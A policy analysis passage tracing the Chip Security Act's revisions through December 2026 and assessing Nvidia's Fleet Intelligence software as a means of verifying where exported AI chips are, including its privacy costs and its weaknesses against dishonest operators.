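The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revision's main clauses, which require the mechanism to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern" and no longer require it to verify the chip's location. A move from Osaka to Tokyo would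 therefore no longer matter for this test.

The reporting duty also changed. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they had to inform BIS. An operator with a congested network connection would therefore have time to fix it before its chips came under suspicion.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The wording does allow Commerce to make them random. Rehman also points out that stronger mechanisms could take about four years, since Commerce has two years to assess them and another two to require them.

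### An assessment before the requirement

In June 2026, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out this timetable:

1. On the day of enactment, Commerce starts to assess which mechanisms would detect smuggling, whether they are feasible and what they would cost.
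2. Within 210 days, it reports its recommendations to Congress.
3. Within 270 days, it proposes regulations.
4. Within one year, it issues a final rule and requires a mechanism for covered chips.

The requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's recommendations, so a skeptical assessment by the department could remove most of it. Commerce could also waive the requirement, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

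| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip was illegally diverted to a destination of concern | The same as in March |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after an assessment |
| What companies report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same as in May | Failure to confirm that a chip was not diverted, including evidence of tampering | The same as in March, but Commerce may leave this duty out |
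| Stronger mechanisms later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Government record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

### The defense bill on December 3, 2026

A member's amendment becomes part of a bill only if the House adopts it, and the two chambers must then agree on a common text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares an NDAA that had passed the full House with one that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee.

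Press accounts in November disagreed about whether the Senate version included the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on November 11 that it already did. Two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described the Act as one of three bills being considered for inclusion. Even if the Korea Times was right, the negotiators could still remove or rewrite the provision.

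As of November 17, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the combined bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On December 3, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before the Senate Banking Committee, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering location trackers and other chip measures. An advocate interviewed for the article estimated the chance that at least a couple of these bills would pass at as high as 65%. That estimate doesn't show that the final defense bill contains the Chip Security Act.

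### The case for a mandate

Supporters of the Chip Security Act start from smuggling cases. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a prosecution over dummy servers and an alleged plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. Export documents alone would be unlikely to expose either scheme. The figures for the alleged plot work out to about $283,000 per chip, which looks more like the price of an eight-GPU server than of a single chip.

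Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. In the same statement, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, linked the bill to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That plan, published in July 2025, recommended exploring location-verification features to make sure AI chips are not in countries of concern. This recommendation is well short of a mandate, but the plan's test is also country-level, which makes it closer to the March 2026 text than to the original bill.

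In the House Select Committee on China's *Smuggling case shows urgent need for bipartisan Chip Security Act*, Moolenaar called for location verification to prevent smuggling. A landmark check alone can only detect smuggling. A chip in Shanghai that fails every check keeps working unless something else disables it, so the check can prevent smuggling only if smugglers expect BIS to act on the failures.

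BIS has few enforcement officers, which is a good reason to automate part of the search. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. Their listed tasks are finishing the regulations, processing license applications, finding unlicensed exporters and writing reports, but the list doesn't explicitly include following up on failed checks.

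Investigating failed checks could become a large job. If a million chips had monthly checks and one in 1,000 failed without an acceptable explanation, BIS would get 1,000 failures a month, or 100 for each of its ten new employees. Many would probably come from the same building with the same faulty connection, so BIS would need fewer investigations. But near a border, where chips in a permitted country often miss a tight cutoff, ten people might not be enough.

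Supporters also argue that better security could lead to looser export controls. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend whether to allow chips with these mechanisms into more countries. For an honest operator in Malaysia or another country where buyers now face licensing, easier access to chips could be worth the trouble of a monthly check. But the amendment doesn't guarantee easier access, because Commerce only has to report any recommendations it has.

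### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its approach "untested," among other criticisms. The association is partly right. The idea of using timed challenges to limit how far away a device can be dates from 1994, but no government has required it for AI chips. "Untested" is the best-supported criticism, because nobody has published an attempt to defeat a landmark check on a real AI chip.

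Parts of the Act would make the problem worse. The June amendment limits the first mechanisms to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment and does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks. This keeps costs down, but the first checks would probably have to rely on the key protection in today's chips, which Tee and Happel doubt can withstand an owner with a laboratory. Commerce must also estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, which a buyer of such a system should want to know. But that estimate is due two years after enactment, a year after the first mechanisms become mandatory.

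The claim "potentially infeasible" has less support. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said of the proposal in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. The company introduced its own requirement for location software in November 2026. Foster's account is secondhand and comes from a sponsor, but it is consistent with the landmark prototype on H100s.

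A landmark check can still be infeasible in some places. Even a fast reply would barely show that the chip near Hanoi was outside China. The June amendment lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company, so it could use pings in Johor and audits around Hanoi.

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman, raises a broader objection about competition. He recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that customers will avoid American AI chips for the same reason, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

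The satellite example shows that burdensome rules can drive buyers away, but Huawei's growth in China is poor evidence about the effect of tracking because US controls already restrict what American companies can sell there. Figures for customers in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, who can choose between American and Chinese chips, would be more useful. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated only part of the cost. It expects companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information to Commerce, but it leaves out the security mechanisms because federal budget law doesn't count conditions on an export license as mandates.

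### Backdoors and kill switches

Chinese officials treated the bill as a security problem soon after its introduction. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief, David Reber, argued in August that a built-in kill switch would give hackers something to exploit.

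A landmark check doesn't need a kill switch, because the landmark never needs the power to give the chip orders. But the check adds risk, because it requires software that handles outside messages and can access one of the chip's most valuable keys. A mistake in that software could expose the key. If the operator's own computer or a relay collected the challenges, the data center wouldn't have to open its firewall to the landmark, but the software inside the chip would still have to be secure.

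The Chinese regulator also has a reasonable concern about closed firmware. A customer who receives it from an American company can't easily tell whether it only signs challenges or does something else as well. Letting customers inspect the firmware and confirm that it matches what runs on the chip would address this concern better than a promise. The June amendment doesn't require this, and its cybersecurity clause is slightly weaker than the one in the earlier July draft. The July clause provided that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the amendment changed this to "meaningfully undermine".

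### A country-level answer

A coarse location claim can meet the location requirement in the 2026 versions. But the June amendment also lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, and demand information for it from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. The amendment doesn't define "location", so Commerce could accept "Brazil" or require a street address. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, because it could help with enforcement and with verifying future treaties. A mandatory record of exact sites would make most of the effort to hide them from BIS pointless.

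The June amendment goes further than the original bill by applying the confidentiality section of the existing export-control law to all of this information. That section generally keeps license information from the public, although the Commerce Secretary can release it in the national interest. The section offers much less protection against a landmark company or chip maker that keeps its own timing data. Commerce must ask for public comments on how companies should share information securely, and the method they use could matter more to customers than the secrecy of BIS's files.

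The list of destinations of concern also affects privacy. The June amendment includes any country under a US arms embargo, plus any others that Commerce adds. Myanmar is under an embargo and is about 1,100 km from Singapore at its nearest point, while Hainan is 1,950 km away. Including Myanmar therefore lowers the cutoff at fiber speed from 19.5 ms to 11 ms for a chip in Johor timed from Singapore. The chip's real reply, at 1.55 ms, still passes easily. But a reply padded to 12 ms to hide the site would fail, and the radius within which the site could stay hidden would shrink from about 950 km to 520 km.

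If Commerce added Indonesia, where BIS already sees a high risk of diversion, timing from Singapore would stop working because the nearest Indonesian islands are less than 25 km from central Singapore, which would put the cutoff below 0.25 ms. Commerce could accept a more distant landmark in Malaysia, but each country it adds makes the check harder for honest operators in neighboring countries to pass and narrows the area where their sites could be.

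The test also doesn't work for chips that BIS has licensed for China. They are legally in a destination of concern, so they would fail a "not in China" check even though nobody had diverted them. If a Chinese company passed such a chip to a military laboratory in the same city, a country-level check would not detect the transfer. Commerce would need an audit or some other evidence of who had the chip.

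None of the texts mentions zero-knowledge proofs, but the June amendment seems to allow them. A landmark that reported only "passed" would fit the clause on pings. A zero-knowledge proof based on the landmark's signed timing could qualify under the final category if Commerce decided that it showed with significant confidence that nobody had diverted the chip. However, techniques must be feasible on the date of enactment. The components of such a proof have been published, but there is no complete system for AI chips, so it might have to wait for the later enhancements.

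Commerce would also have to propose how the rules apply in countries with data-localization or privacy laws, and offer flexibility where those laws call for new approaches. This provision may be the best opportunity to use a private proof. A host country could keep the landmarks' signed timings inside its borders while the operator sent BIS only a proof that the chip had met the cutoff.

### Remote users

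A chip in Johor could pass every location check while a company in Shenzhen rented it over the internet. The June amendment tells Commerce to look for ways to detect whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip, but the mechanism Commerce must then require only has to detect diversion. The original bill would at least have made Commerce study how to check what work chips were doing, but the July draft removed that item.

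BIS addressed remote access separately, through the license requirement in its November 2026 rule. The White House has also added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defense negotiations, according to the Korea Times. Enforcing either measure requires evidence about customers, such as contracts, payment records or usage logs. An operator that has kept its address private may find these records harder to hand over.

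## Nvidia's location software, from optional tool to requirement, 2025–2026

Nvidia began to require location software before Congress had decided on the Chip Security Act. On November 30, 2026, it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence, a program that reports which Nvidia chips they have and where the chips are. A year earlier, Nvidia had presented the same software as an optional tool for keeping data centers running well. Nvidia has published little about how the software locates a chip.

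### An optional tool for data centers

In December 2025, news outlets reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the feature used the confidential-computing functions in the company's latest chips and estimated a chip's position from delays in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. Customers would install it themselves, and it would come first to Blackwell chips. Nvidia was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Wccftech, citing an official Nvidia statement, reported that the technology indicated the country where a chip was operating.

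Nvidia said much less about location in its own announcement that month. It described an opt-in service that would monitor power use, temperature, errors and utilization, and could read data from a GPU but not change its settings. Nvidia also said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, so any tracking would come from software the customer had chosen to install. That may have reassured foreign buyers, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that an optional tool might be of limited use against smugglers.

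An early version had the name GPU Health. Nvidia released the service generally, at no charge, in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026).

### What the agent sends to Nvidia

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a program that the operator installs on each server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent gets GPU data through Nvidia's driver and monitoring software, and the rest of its data from the server's operating system. By default, it sends health data to Nvidia every minute.

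Nvidia publishes a list of the data the agent collects, which includes each GPU's serial number and unique identifier, the server's name, its private and public IP addresses, the hardware addresses of its network connections, and the time it last started. The agent also records dozens of measurements of the processors' workload, power use and errors.

For newer chips, the agent adds an attestation. Nvidia describes the process in its post on the general release:

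1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its configuration.
2. The GPU signs them, using a certificate on the chip that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares them with the values that Nvidia expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

This happens once a day by default. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, during enrollment the agent also stores the address of a server that supplies nonces (one-time random numbers). The attestation therefore presumably includes a fresh challenge.

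Nvidia supports Fleet Intelligence on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but supports attestation only on the last two. An H100, a Hopper chip, therefore can't prove its identity through the service, and Nvidia gets its serial number only as ordinary data from the operator's computer. Independent researchers have nonetheless used H100s in a prototype landmark check.

### Where the location comes from

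Nvidia's list of collected data does not include a delay measurement or a country. For the April version of the agent's published code, pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026) also shows no field for a measured location, though one function takes the server's public IP address and returns information about its provider.

The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data center, state or country. In that version, the operator assigns each machine to a zone. In later versions, the operator passes the zone to the agent, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned", according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*. A zone labeled "Malaysia" may therefore show only what the operator entered, although Tom's Hardware took the zones to mean that the software could detect where the hardware was.

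The missing delay field doesn't prove that Nvidia gave up on timing, because its servers could time the replies themselves without the agent recording anything. But Nvidia has not published:

- how many servers take part, or where they are
- the signal speed and the cutoffs it uses to turn a delay into a country
- how often the software gives the wrong country or rejects an honest operator
- any test against an operator who tried to cheat.

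Without these details, outsiders can't interpret the result. If the software places a chip in Vietnam, the reply might have been fast enough to rule out China, or Vietnam might be the best guess from an IP address, which would be weak evidence. Ruling out China by timing would be a considerable achievement for a chip near Hanoi, because the reply would have to arrive within about 1.35 ms, assuming signals travel at fiber speed.

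### From private assurances to a public requirement

Nvidia's critics had suspected for some time that it could do more about smuggling than it admitted. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer contrasted this with reports that vendors in Shenzhen openly sold H100s and that $1 billion worth of chips had reached China in three months. In March 2026, senators quoted Huang's statement in a letter about an indictment alleging a plan to send about $510 million worth of servers to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

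Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately given assurance that it could comply with the Chip Security Act, which supported that suspicion. Infobae, summarizing his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that he didn't ask why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily if it was technically possible. When the magazine asked Nvidia about the issue in early October, the company avoided the question and replied that the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had.

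A company can believe both that tracking is feasible and that smuggling is too small a problem to justify it. But if Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia's reluctance was not mainly technical.

Pressure on Nvidia increased sharply in November. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, and House committees were due to question him on December 1.

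Nvidia announced the new requirement the day before that interview. It applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. They must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still where they are authorized to be.

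Nvidia said that more than 100,000 GPUs were already covered. That is fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, according to an estimate cited by CAIS Action Fund. Nvidia has not said how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States or what will happen to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

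### Huang's testimony

Huang had previously denied that smuggling was happening, but on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him blaming a complicated supply chain in which the chips leak out "from our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

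Huang told the committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. When Nvidia announced the software a year earlier, it confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would be used against smugglers. Huang also argued that no company can stop smuggling alone, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

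He gave one example of a customer that Nvidia came to suspect without the help of software. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because inspectors at Megaspeed's data centers got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports him saying that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia is still investigating.

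The critics at the hearings were more concerned with Nvidia's conduct than with its software. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors about chip diversion, which he denied. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

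Scott's question also applies to Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia sells the chips, writes the agent, runs the attestation service and, if it uses timing, runs the timing servers. BIS would be relying on Nvidia to report its own customers for breaking the rules. Nvidia has good reasons to be honest, including the risk of prosecution, but BIS or an independent auditor could remove much of the doubt by running some of the timing servers.

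### When the owner may cheat

Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for operators who wanted accurate readings of their own equipment. They had no reason to falsify the data, so it made sense to give them control. Nvidia's *Configuration* describes settings that let the operator choose how often attestation runs or switch it off, leave whole categories of data out of the reports, and send traffic through a proxy. The operator can also withdraw a machine from the service, for instance when retiring it. These controls are normal for monitoring software, but for a compliance check Nvidia would have to say which settings are compulsory and treat departures from them as failures. It has not published any such rules.

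Even with fixed settings, the agent would still run on a computer that the owner controls. The agent's code is open source, so customers can confirm that it collects only what Nvidia says it does, but they can also modify it. Keeping the code secret would only slow down a determined owner. The attestation checks the GPU's configuration, and Nvidia's description doesn't mention any check that the agent itself is genuine.

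| What Nvidia receives | Where it comes from | What a dishonest owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed measurements | The GPU, if it is a Blackwell or Vera Rubin | Forward them from a GPU somewhere else |
| GPU serial number | Monitoring software on the server | Report another number, unless Nvidia matches it to the signature |
| Public IP address | The server's network connection | Use a proxy |
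| Compute zone | The operator | Enter a false one |
| Delay to Nvidia's servers, if Nvidia measures it | Presumably Nvidia's clock | Only add delay, provided that the GPU itself has to reply |

The signature is the hardest of these to fake. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used hair dryers to move labels from real servers to dummy servers, according to a March 2026 letter published by Senator Cotton's office. A label from a Blackwell server would not help a dummy pass attestation.

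But a valid signature doesn't show where the GPU is. Suppose a server in Penang runs the agent and forwards signed measurements from a GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,400 km away. The round trip between them adds at least 24 ms in fiber. That delay would go unnoticed in an attestation like io.net's, which takes at least 30 seconds. Even if Fleet Intelligence needed only one second, normal variation could hide the delay. Timing the server's connection wouldn't reveal the GPU's location either, because the server is in Penang.

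This relay works if Nvidia assumes that the GPU is in the same place as the computer that reports on it. As in the landmark schemes, the defense is to make the GPU itself produce the timed reply. TRT World's description of confidential computing combined with delays would fit such a check. Nvidia is better placed than anyone to build one because it writes the firmware. Until Nvidia explains what it measures, BIS has no public basis for relying on the software's result when an operator may be dishonest.

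Hopper chips have a more basic weakness because they don't sign anything in this system. For them, the requirement depends on data that the owner could alter and on Nvidia's visits to the site.

### Making silence suspicious

Fleet Intelligence could still make smuggling harder, even if its location estimates are poor. If every chip has to report once a day, a shell company that diverts chips to China has to stay in business and keep them connected to its account, rather than disappear after shipping them. Nvidia would also have a reason to investigate chips that never enroll, or that stop reporting a week after delivery, without calculating any distances.

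This depends on Nvidia knowing which chips to expect. Huang's description of the supply chain suggests that Nvidia often may not know, because server makers and distributors resell the chips several times. Nvidia would need records from those companies that link each chip's serial number to the final customer.

The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so a shell company posing as a manufacturer or a research institute would apparently not have to install the software. If the rule had existed in 2025, it would probably have covered Megaspeed, which might have found it harder to explain missing GPUs than to keep inspectors away from a few boxes. The software might still not have shown where the GPUs were.

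### A country for the dashboard, an address for Nvidia

According to Wccftech, the location result is only a country. But Nvidia needs much more detailed data to produce that result, and the agent sends even more than Nvidia needs for it. The public IP address alone can reveal the approximate site. The serial numbers show how many GPUs of each kind are at each site, and the utilization data shows how busy they are. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting.

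Utilization data may be more sensitive for a cloud company than its address. Nvidia supplies the company's competitors and also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs of its own in a service called DGX Cloud. It could learn from the agent when a customer's business was growing or when half its chips were idle. Nvidia says that customers manage the telemetry, and that it will gather anonymous fault data from all users to help predict failures. It has not said whether neoclouds that have to run the software may withhold utilization data, which has no obvious use in a location check.

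An operator could leave out some data or connect through a proxy either to protect its privacy or to hide that chips had been diverted. Nvidia could avoid having to tell these motives apart by separating the software's compliance function from its monitoring function. A compliance agent would need to send only the chip's signed identity and its timed replies, not temperatures, workloads or server names.

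It is less clear what location data BIS will see. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the software verifies each chip's location so that export officials can audit the chips, but does not specify whether those officials get a country, an IP address or a street address. Nvidia could give BIS a list of serial numbers with a country beside each one. That would keep the sites out of government files, but BIS would have to trust Nvidia's calculation.

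The operator can't hide its site's location from Nvidia in any case, because Nvidia intends to inspect customers' premises after delivery.
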